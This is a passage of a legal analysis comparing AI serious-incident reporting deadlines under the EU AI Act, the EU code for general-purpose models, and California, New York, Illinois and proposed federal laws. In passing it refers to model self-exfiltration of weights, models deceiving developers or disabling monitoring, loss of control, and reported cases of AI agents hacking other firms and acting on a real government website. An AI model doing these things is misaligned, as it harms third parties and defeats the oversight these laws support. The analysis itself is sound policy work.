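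The fact that suspicion triggers reporting matters far more here than the number of days allowed. *Medical Devices*, a page by the Croatian regulator HALMED, lists what a device manufacturer should consider when assessing a causal link, including medical plausibility, the opinion of healthcare professionals and previous similar incidents. An emergency doctor's view that the low ranking delayed treatment would surely be enough for a suspicion. The company should therefore report on 7 March, while its engineers are still looking for the fault.

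On Friday 10 March, hospitals in Portugal and Poland find that the software has misranked patients in the same way, with serious injuries in both countries. The two-day deadline now applies if the fault breaches EU law. It may breach the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate and robust, but even software that meets this requirement will sometimes fail. If there is a breach, it fits both patterns in the definition, and the company has until Sunday 12 March to report. Otherwise, no deadline gets shorter, even though the same fault is injuring people in three countries. In either case, the company must also report to the Portuguese and Polish authorities, because Article 73 requires each incident to be reported to the authorities of the country where it occurred.

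Even the Sunday deadline is open to argument. Casus Consulting's *MDCG 2023-3 MDR Vigilance* summarises the EU's guidance on devices, under which the day of awareness is day zero and weekends count. The Commission's draft on Article 73 has no counting rule. A general EU regulation from 1971 requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days, so the company might claim it has until Tuesday 14 March.

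In reality, software that assesses individual patients is usually a medical device. Article 73(10) then limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights duties, and the company reports the injury and the death under the device regulation, which is stricter at every stage.

| Event | AI Act, if the software is not a device | Device regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: injury | Immediately if a link is reasonably likely; 16 March at the latest | Immediately on suspicion; 11 March at the latest |
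| 7 March: death | Immediately on suspicion; 11 or 17 March at the latest | Immediately on suspicion; 11 March at the latest if it is the same incident |
| 10 March: same fault in three countries | 12 March if the fault breaches EU law; otherwise no change | 12 March if this is when the company learns of a serious public health threat |

Under the device regulation, the two-day deadline might apply even earlier. If the company realised on 3 March that the fault was endangering patients in other Belgian hospitals, it would probably have to report a serious public health threat by 5 March, whether or not there had been a case abroad or a breach of the law.

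### Sectors with their own reporting rules

Article 73(9) contains a similar exemption for other sectors, covering providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in infrastructure, credit and hiring. Under the AI Act, a provider already subject to an EU law with equivalent reporting duties reports only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. Taylor Wessing describes duplicate reporting as one of the biggest concerns for businesses and considers the draft's clarification much needed.

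That clarification leaves little of the two-day tier for infrastructure. According to the European Commission's draft, digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity are already covered by reporting rules in the NIS2 directive and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Article 73 would require reports about AI systems in those sectors only for breaches of rights. One of the draft's examples is a system that rations electricity by cutting off low-income areas first. So if an AI system destroyed a region's transformers, Article 73 would require a report only if the blackout was discriminatory. On this reading, the company in the earlier grid example, where a man died when his ventilator lost power, might not have to report the incident under the AI Act at all.

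Both directives require a first notice within 24 hours, and both cover incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that already have. However, they bind the electricity company and not necessarily the firm that sold it the AI system. Article 73(9) exempts only providers that are themselves subject to equivalent duties, so under the Act's wording the software firm must still report within two days. The draft instead exempts systems by sector, which could leave the people who best understand the AI system with no duty to report to any authority. This blanket exemption is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, where the Commission treats an irreversible disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act too if an AI system caused it and an operator reported it under NIS2.

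The infrastructure tier, where it applies, is narrow because it covers only "irreversible" disruptions. Under the draft, an imminent threat to life is one sign that a disruption is serious, but a three-day blackout in January could threaten hundreds of lives and still fall outside the two-day tier because the power came back.

### The unfinished guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission only published a draft on 26 September. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it invited examples of overlap with other reporting rules. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins gave 7 November 2025 as the closing date for comments and expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. That summer, the Future of Privacy Forum noted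 that the Commission had still not published the final version, and none seems to have appeared by late November.

Companies have reason to want one. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, describes broad industry criticism of the undefined or vague terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The draft clarifies some of these terms. For example, it counts a condition that requires hospitalisation as serious harm to health and excludes property damage of 5% or less of the purchase price. Other parts are incomplete. The list of circumstances in which a deployer may treat a provider as unreachable has one entry followed by a placeholder, and the Commission postponed explaining how Article 73 fits with data protection law and several product laws.

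### Which systems Article 73 will cover

Article 73 took effect before the high-risk rules it depends on because the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) postponed only parts of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

Many systems will stay outside Article 73 even after December 2027. The Act will not apply to the operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk rules took effect, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, this exemption applies to a type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the rules took effect can keep selling identical ones. If one hospital bought a triage system in November 2027, a private hospital could install the same version in 2029 and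 nobody would owe an Article 73 report for it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 73, although the Commission's draft still lists machinery among the products covered. The Commission has to add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the EU's machinery regulation by 2 August 2028, so makers of industrial robots will probably face the same three deadlines.

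## The EU code for general-purpose models: the added five-day tier

Article 55 of the AI Act, which SpringLex reproduces, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes this duty. The only deadlines in days come from a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the code's tiers follow Article 73, but it adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

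### The four tiers

Under Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a company that has signed the code must send an initial report within:

- two days, if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, if it led to a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days, if it led to a death;
- fifteen days, if it led to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or to a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

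The company must then submit an updated report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day tier includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", in which a thief or the model itself takes the weights out of the developer's secure storage. The code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer", so an intruder who opens the files without copying them may trigger the deadline.

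The tier also explicitly covers cyberattacks, including attacks on other organisations that the model carries out or helps with. This partly fills a gap in the infrastructure tier. A three-day blackout is reversible, so the two-day deadline doesn't apply, but if hackers used the model to cause it, the developer has five days to report it instead of fifteen.

The code has no tier for widespread infringements. If the discriminatory recruitment system in the earlier example ran on a general-purpose model, the system's provider would have two days to report under Article 73, while the model's developer would have fifteen days under the code. That difference is reasonable because the provider can see the rejections and the developer usually can't.

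### When the clock starts

Deadlines under Article 73 run from when a company learns of the incident, but under the code they run from when a developer learns of its model's involvement, which may be weeks later. If a bank announces a break-in on 1 June and a developer discovers on 20 June that the hackers used its model, the developer's five-day deadline is 25 June.

"Involvement" could mean either that the victim used the model or that the model contributed to the death. Suppose a man dies of an overdose of heart medication, and on 1 March a newspaper reports that he had asked a chatbot about the dose. On 8 March the developer finds the conversation and sees that the chatbot recommended ten times the right amount. The ten days end on 11 March under the first meaning and on 18 March under the second.

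The code also replaces Article 73's various tests of causation with a single one. A signatory must report when it can "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. For deaths, this test is stricter than Article 73's, which requires only suspicion, and a one-in-ten chance that the model contributed would probably not meet it. The code omits the word "immediately", which precedes each limit in Article 73. But Commitment 9 repeats the Act's "without undue delay", so a developer that has all the facts on day one can't safely wait until day ten.

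A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could give companies a reason not to look for incidents. The code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report incidents.

### Why a theft comes before a death

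A developer has five days to report the theft of model weights but ten to report a death, even though stolen weights don't hurt anybody by themselves. The drafters don't explain this difference in their published notes, but there is a good reason for it. A developer can usually prevent a second death without anyone's help by changing or withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't control a stolen copy, which the thief can run without safeguards and pass on to others. Others, such as the police or the operators of networks that the thief might attack, could still limit the damage, but only if they know about the theft. In the delay model, p (the share of the harm that an alerted authority could prevent) is therefore higher when the danger is outside the company's control. With the illustrative values used earlier, a deadline of five days instead of ten makes sense if the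 preventable harm per day is about 2.7 times as high.

A breach may also be quicker to confirm than a model's role in a death. Server logs can show within a day that somebody copied the weights, but establishing the model's role may require reviewing medical records and months of conversations.

The order of the deadlines doesn't always match the danger. If a contractor copies the weights onto a drive and the police arrest him with the only stolen copy, the threat is over, but the developer still has just five days to report. If the chatbot in the overdose case gives the same wrong answer to two people a day and its developer can't find a reliable fix, reporting on day ten instead of day five exposes ten more people. Doctors and pharmacists could warn patients if they knew.

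Five days is too long for an attack that is still going on, because hackers can do a lot of damage in the four days after a NIS2 early warning would have been due. NIS2 may not cover the developer, and the AI Office is not a cybersecurity response team, so the organisations best placed to stop the attack might never hear from the developer. The tier still improves on Article 73, which sets no deadline for reporting a theft that hasn't harmed anyone yet.

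### Does a harmless breach count?

The code leaves some doubt about whether the five-day tier covers the theft of a model's weights when the theft has caused no harm. Commitment 9 is about "serious incidents", and under the glossary the AI Act's definition of a term prevails over any competing one. The Act's definition of "serious incident" doesn't mention cybersecurity. On a strict reading, a theft would count only after it led to one of the harms the Act lists, unless losing the weights is itself serious harm to property.

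The drafters probably didn't intend this, since naming the theft of weights would have had little point if the tier applied only after somebody had used them to do harm. A signatory would be wise to report within the five days. But the code can't extend what Article 55 requires, so if the AI Office fined a developer for reporting a harmless theft late, the developer would have a decent argument on appeal.

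Latham & Watkins cite the criteria for reporting serious incidents as an example of the questions that the code leaves unanswered. Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach to the EU, as it did. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

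The glossary doesn't define a "serious" cybersecurity breach. A model with hundreds of millions of users will play some part in many attacks, if only by helping to write a phishing email. If all of them count, the AI Office will receive far more reports than it can use, although signatories may combine similar incidents from the same reporting period. If only the worst count, each company has to decide for itself which attacks qualify. All four deadlines also apply "save in exceptional circumstances", another phrase the code leaves undefined and one that Article 73 does not contain. A developer in the middle of a major breach could plausibly call its circumstances exceptional, which would weaken the five-day tier in the cases where it is most needed.

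### How the drafts changed

Independent experts wrote the code in several rounds, and their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set no fixed reporting deadlines. Whether a delay was undue depended on the incident's severity, whether it was ongoing, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond to it. Signatories were to avoid delay particularly when an incident was ongoing.

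These criteria are close to the variables in the delay model, and they are a better guide than the final tiers to when a report is useful. They would have put the chatbot with the wrong dose ahead of the contractor in the car park. But they are hard to enforce, because a company that took twelve days could nearly always argue that nobody could have responded sooner.

People who commented on an earlier draft wanted clearer timelines and agreed that tiers might be appropriate. In response, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, adapted the rules in Article 73. It already included the five-day tier, but several details changed before July.

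| Incident | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days; no mention of suspected links | 2 days; a reasonably likely link is enough |
| Cybersecurity | 5 days from awareness of the incident; no mention of suspected links | 5 days from awareness of the model's involvement; a reasonably likely link is enough |
| Gravest harm to a person | 10 days for "grave harm to a person's physical integrity"; any suspicion is enough | 10 days for a death; the link must be reasonably likely |
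| Other serious harm | 15 days; a reasonably likely link is enough | 15 days; a reasonably likely link is enough |

The final version is stricter about infrastructure failures and breaches, which a developer now has to report even if it can't yet prove that its model was the cause. It is more lenient about injuries. A developer whose model contributed to an accident that left someone paralysed now has fifteen days to report it, instead of the ten in the third draft.

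The experts also dropped a useful provision from the second draft, which let a company send the AI Office the same report it had already filed on an incident under another framework, such as NIS2. Commitment 9 no longer allows this, even though the new tier covers the kind of incident that companies are most likely to have already reported elsewhere.

### Who has to meet the deadlines

The deadlines bind only companies that choose to sign. According to the European Commission's list, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta refused to sign any part of the code, claiming that it restricts innovation. TechInformed noted that the initial list included no Chinese companies.

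Many of the other signatories are small firms that probably don't have a model in the regulated class. In a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The experts warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold within a few years.

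A company that hasn't signed the code still has to report without undue delay, but it can show compliance in other ways. Meta, for instance, could set its own deadlines and defend them to the AI Office. If it took twelve days to report a theft of model weights, officials might well compare that with the code's five-day deadline, though Article 55 doesn't require them to. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives companies a reason to accept the shorter deadlines.

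Signing the code gives a company only a partial defence. Article 55 lets companies rely on the code until a harmonised European standard replaces it, but only the standard will create a legal presumption of compliance. The preamble to the third draft acknowledged that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". So a developer that reports a death on day ten has met the code's deadline, but the AI Office could still find undue delay if the developer knew everything on day two.

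The reporting duty began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office's power to enforce it began a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models the experts named as examples of what the rules cover.

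The AI Office can now fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. By October the office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, though Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches.

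The AI Office may not be able to act quickly on the reports it receives. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts behind the code had called for a safety unit of 100. National authorities must take measures within seven days of receiving an Article 73 report, but neither Article 55 nor the code gives the AI Office a deadline for responding to a report about a general-purpose model.

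## US state laws: 24 hours for imminent danger

California, New York and Illinois shorten their reporting deadlines when danger is imminent, but not when harm is more severe. California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois reused most of its wording.

### California's two duties

SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The office's reporting form need only ask for four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Writing that takes less than 15 days, so the developer can use the rest of the time to find out what happened and decide whether the law covers it.

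The 24 hours start when the developer discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which can be well after it discovers the incident itself. If a developer learns of an injury on 1 March and realises on 10 March that the same fault is about to injure others, it has until 11 March to disclose the danger.

The urgent disclosure goes to the police or another suitable authority instead of the Office of Emergency Services. An early version of the bill sent every report to the state Attorney General. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the police and similar authorities could respond to an emergency in ways the Attorney General might not. In the delay model, a recipient better able to respond raises p, the share of the harm that an alerted authority could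 prevent.

SB 53 leaves the developer to work out which authority to contact. If a model that runs in San Francisco is endangering patients in Ohio, the right authority could be the Ohio police, the FBI or a health department. The Office of Emergency Services has to set up a channel for the fifteen-day reports, but the law doesn't require one for the urgent disclosures or specify what they must contain. A local police station could receive an urgent disclosure and not know what to do with it.

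If a developer wrongly decides that a danger isn't imminent and files only the ordinary report, the office can't easily make up for the mistake, either. SB 53 allows the office to pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but its list of recipients does not include local police.

Companies also have a small incentive to choose the slower route. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law only if companies submit them to the Office of Emergency Services. A disclosure to the police would need another exemption, such as the one for investigative files.

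### Whether the fifteen-day report is still due

The natural reading of SB 53 is that a developer must still file the fifteen-day report after alerting the police. This reading has good support. The committee wrote in its September 2025 analysis that developers would "then still have 15 days" to report the incident to the office, and Californian courts often consult such analyses when a statute is unclear.

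The doubt comes from the words "subject to", which were not in the July draft. The opening summary of the September analysis adds to the doubt by giving the deadline as 15 days "unless" the threat is imminent. But "subject to" could just as well be a warning that having 15 days for one report doesn't excuse a late call to the police.

If the 24-hour disclosure replaced the report, the Office of Emergency Services might never hear of the most dangerous incidents. Those incidents would then also be missing from the anonymised summary that the office must produce every year from January 2027, because the summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed.

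### Why most dangers fall outside the 24-hour rule

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. The table compares the three state laws' narrow definition of this term with broader ones from the version of SB 53 that the committee proposed in July 2025 and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill.

| Kind of incident | SB 53, July 2025 proposal | State laws as enacted | FRONTIER Act bill |
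|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft | No harm needed | Must result in death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Must cause harm | Must cause harm | Must cause harm |
| Loss of control of a model | Must cause death, bodily injury or property loss | Must cause death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it | No harm needed | No harm needed, but must show materially increased catastrophic risk | No harm needed, but must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
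| A model's first crossing of a danger threshold that its developer has set | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The enacted laws thus require harm to have already occurred for every kind of incident except deception. For a catastrophic risk, that harm may have to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, because on a strict reading the risk has not materialised until then. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

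Suppose a developer learns on Monday that a criminal group has stolen its model's weights and plans to use them on Thursday to attack a city's water supply. Nobody has been hurt yet, so none of the three laws requires the developer to tell anyone, though most companies would surely call the police anyway. The 24-hour rule would apply only after the first person fell ill.

The committee's example of an incident that needs urgent notice has the same problem. In both analyses, the example is a developer that detects that its model has helped to develop a bioweapon. Under the July proposal, this might have been reportable as the first crossing of a danger threshold. The enacted law dropped that kind of incident, so the developer would have no duty to report the weapon until it had harmed people.

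If no harm has occurred, the 24-hour deadline applies only when a model's deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model that secretly disables its developer's monitoring and does nothing further might meet the first condition but would be unlikely to meet the second.

The rule is still useful when someone has been hurt and others are in danger. If thieves use a stolen model to shut down a hospital's ventilators and a patient dies, the developer must report the incident within 24 hours, while the thieves can still attack other hospitals. In practice, the tier can prevent a second injury much more often than a first. That is a modest result for a law like New York's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* declares timely reporting essential to inform authorities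 of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act keeps California's 24-hour rule almost word for word but cuts the default deadline to 72 hours. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, this office may forward reports to other government bodies, and in deciding whether to do so it may consider factors including the incident's severity and "potential ongoing risks". Officials can therefore weigh both severity and continuing danger after a report arrives, although only danger affects the deadline.

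Illinois has the same two deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the 24-hour notice as separate from the 72-hour report, which fits the reading that a developer owes both.

Published accounts disagree about when reporting begins in Illinois. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 January 2027, and Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, says the reporting duty starts then. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin for large developers on 1 January 2028. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives that date for the start of annual audits, so the law firm probably applied the audit date to the other duties too, and 2027 is the safer date for developers to plan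 around.

Suppose the invented office lifts run on a frontier model that operates in California, New York and Illinois. At 9 a.m. on Monday 3 May 2027, the model's developer discovers that a loss of control has injured two passengers. Other lifts are still running, so the developer must alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and its report to California by 18 May. One call could probably meet the 24-hour requirement in all three laws, since each requires only disclosure to an appropriate authority.

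The RAISE Act covers any frontier model that its developer builds, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so nearly every widely available model will qualify. A developer that has to send New York a report within 72 hours gains little from waiting another twelve days to send California the same information, so New York's 72-hour default may in practice become the national one.

The 24-hour tier can bring a warning forward by fourteen days in California, but by at most two days in New York and Illinois, where the change of recipient probably matters more than the time saved.

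### How legislators settled on the deadlines

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much more demanding California bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. It would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Attorney General. The parts of the veto message that the committee quotes criticise the bill for focusing on the largest models and don't mention incident reporting.

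Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them too. SB 53 took up the idea and set a single deadline of fifteen days. By then, New York's legislature had passed the first version of the RAISE Act, which allowed only 72 hours.

In its July analysis, the committee raised this gap and questioned whether an effective response to an incident required prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right person to deal with an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to add the 24-hour tier. He kept the 15-day deadline for all other incidents, which is longer than New York's.

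The committee's proposed wording was slightly stricter than the final law because it required disclosure "as soon as practicable", and within 24 hours at the latest. The enacted text keeps only the 24-hour limit, so a developer that is ready to call the police after one hour may lawfully wait until the deadline.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. Wiener kept both reporting deadlines but made other changes to address opponents' concerns. According to the committee's September analysis, these included narrowing the definition of a critical safety incident, so that some kinds count only if they cause actual harm, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

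New York's bargaining ended similarly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and a second act then replaced its text. The first version would have covered a theft of model weights that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The replacement keeps the 72-hour deadline but adopts California's narrower definition and its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. It also reduces the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

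It makes sense for companies to care more about the definition than the deadline. Twelve extra days help a developer that has to report, but a narrower definition may mean it never has to. A narrower definition also hurts the public more than a longer deadline does. A report of a stolen model on day fifteen could still help prevent an attack, but if the law covers the theft only after someone is injured, the required report would come too late to prevent that injury.

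Illinois adopted New York's deadlines in SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Springfield Business Journal reports that he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation.

### Bills in Congress

Less than three weeks later, on 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. It was referred to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post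 on the forum LessWrong.

The 24-hour tier would be far more useful under the bill's definition, which covers theft of weights and loss of control before they hurt anyone. In the water-supply example, the developer would have to warn the police by Tuesday, two days before the planned attack.

However, the bill's deadlines are drafted worse than California's. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, under which developers report only to a law enforcement agency. On a literal reading, the Commerce Department would receive reports of ordinary incidents but might not hear about the most dangerous ones, even though the bill would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers' independent assessors would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, which partly fixes the problem. Requiring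 both reports would be a simpler fix.

The federal 24-hour period also starts when the developer discovers an incident "that poses" an imminent risk. If the developer learns of the incident on 1 March but recognises the danger only on 10 March, the deadline arguably passed on 2 March. Under California's wording, the period starts when the developer discovers the danger, which avoids this problem.

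The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the bill targets. It would shorten California's default deadline from fifteen days to three and require reports of more incidents in all three states, whereas federal bills that override state laws often weaken them. State attorneys general could opt to receive copies of reports sent to the Under Secretary.

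Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would instead set two deadlines. According to the business news outlet PYMNTS, companies would have seven days after discovering certain dangerous incidents to notify the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious threats. The 48-hour deadline applies only to the department, so if a company used all seven days, Congress might not hear of a grave threat until day nine.

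### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a real State Department website. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to notify federal officials.

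As Hoefer describes it, the demand has no severity tiers. Companies would have to disclose an incident immediately whether a model filled in the wrong web form or helped attack a hospital. That could work if a short message were enough and officials had time to read them all. But the task force is interested in breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and models that escape control, and users of popular chatbots attempt jailbreaks constantly. Without a severity threshold, companies would have to choose which incidents to report. The demand is not legislation, so a company that chose badly would probably risk the government's displeasure more than a fine.

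Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance at about the same time. It covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses that create a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Imminence therefore helps determine whether an event is worth sharing under the guidance, while under the state laws it matters only after an event has qualified for reporting.

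### Accepting a federal standard instead

California and New York may each accept compliance with a federal standard in place of their own reporting rules. In each state, the agency that receives reports may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. The state will treat the developer as compliant as long as it does so, and as violating state law if it doesn't.

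Because guidance documents qualify, a state could make voluntary federal guidance binding on any company that opts in. The guidance would still have to match the state's deadlines closely enough, and each proposal would fare differently:

- The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines would probably qualify in both states, although the bill would displace the state rules anyway.
- Moran's seven days would be stricter than California's default and laxer than New York's. The absence of a 24-hour tier for companies should disqualify the bill in both states.
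- A duty to disclose "immediately" sounds stricter than any state deadline, but a state might hesitate to accept it without a definition of the word.

In New York, a developer that follows a federal standard must send copies of its incident reports to the state at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so the state could designate a federal standard and then depend on federal officials to tell it about incidents.

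### OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53, a month after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face without triggering the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Politico report on the request. The company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model that has not yet reached that total during training may not count.

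The request is about which incidents the law should cover, not how soon companies should report them. But if California made this conduct a fifth kind of critical safety incident, nearly every case would fall under the default deadline, because the theft of confidential information rarely threatens anyone's life. A company whose agents were still inside another firm's network would have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 would not require it to warn the firm. To require earlier reports, legislators would also have to widen the 24-hour tier, for example to include any ongoing intrusion.

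## What counts as imminent danger

Under the three American state laws, a developer's duty to warn someone within 24 hours depends on whether the danger is "imminent". None of the laws defines the word, and no state agency seems to have published guidance on it.

The word "imminent" covers both how soon harm would follow and how probable it is. Suppose a flaw in a hospital's dosing software is almost certain to poison somebody within the next two years, while a runaway agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting the power to an intensive care unit tonight. The first harm is more probable, but the second would happen sooner. A lawyer could argue that both dangers are imminent, or that neither is.

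The state laws refer to an incident that "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be imminent, so a danger that exists today would qualify even if nobody were likely to die before next year. The default deadline would then apply mainly to incidents that are already over. The literal reading may be broader than the legislators intended, since most people would take "an imminent risk of death" to mean that somebody may die soon. The voluntary federal guidance on control incidents mentions a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk, which suggests that its drafters also considered imminence narrower than foreseeability.

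### Definitions in older American laws

The strictest use of "imminent" comes from the rules on who may sue in federal court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that people who feared government surveillance could not challenge it unless the injury was "certainly impending". This standard requires near certainty, although the Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a substantial risk instead.

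The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines an imminent danger as one that "could reasonably be expected" to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement can remove it. The agency that enforces the Act also counts exposure to toxic substances whose harm may come much later, provided that the exposure is happening now and can be expected to shorten lives.

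The Mine Act of 1977 also requires a reasonable expectation of harm, but the harm must be expected before the mine could fix the problem. Judges have disagreed about how likely the accident must be. In 1974, a federal appeals court upheld a decision that required an accident to be at least as likely as not. The commission that reviews mine safety cases declined to endorse that test in 1980. In a 1991 case involving Utah Power & Light, it looked for a reasonable potential for death or serious injury within a short time.

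Environmental law has the loosest definition. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, courts can order a company to clean up waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. The Supreme Court explained in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996) that the threat must exist now, though its effects may not be felt until later. KFC lost because it had cleaned up the contaminated soil before it sued the previous owners for the cost. In 2006, an appeals court upheld an order for a chemical company to pay for a study of mercury in Maine's Penobscot River, although nobody had yet proved that the mercury was harming anyone.

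Federal health privacy rules let a hospital or doctor disclose a patient's records to prevent or lessen a "serious and imminent threat" to someone's health or safety. The rules don't specify how soon or how probable the harm must be. The hospital or doctor must act on a good-faith belief and disclose only to someone reasonably able to reduce the threat, which can include the intended victim. In 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed replacing "imminent" with "reasonably foreseeable", partly because it worried that clinicians were withholding information when they couldn't tell how soon a patient might act.

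| Area of law | How probable the harm must be | How soon it must come |
|---|---|---|
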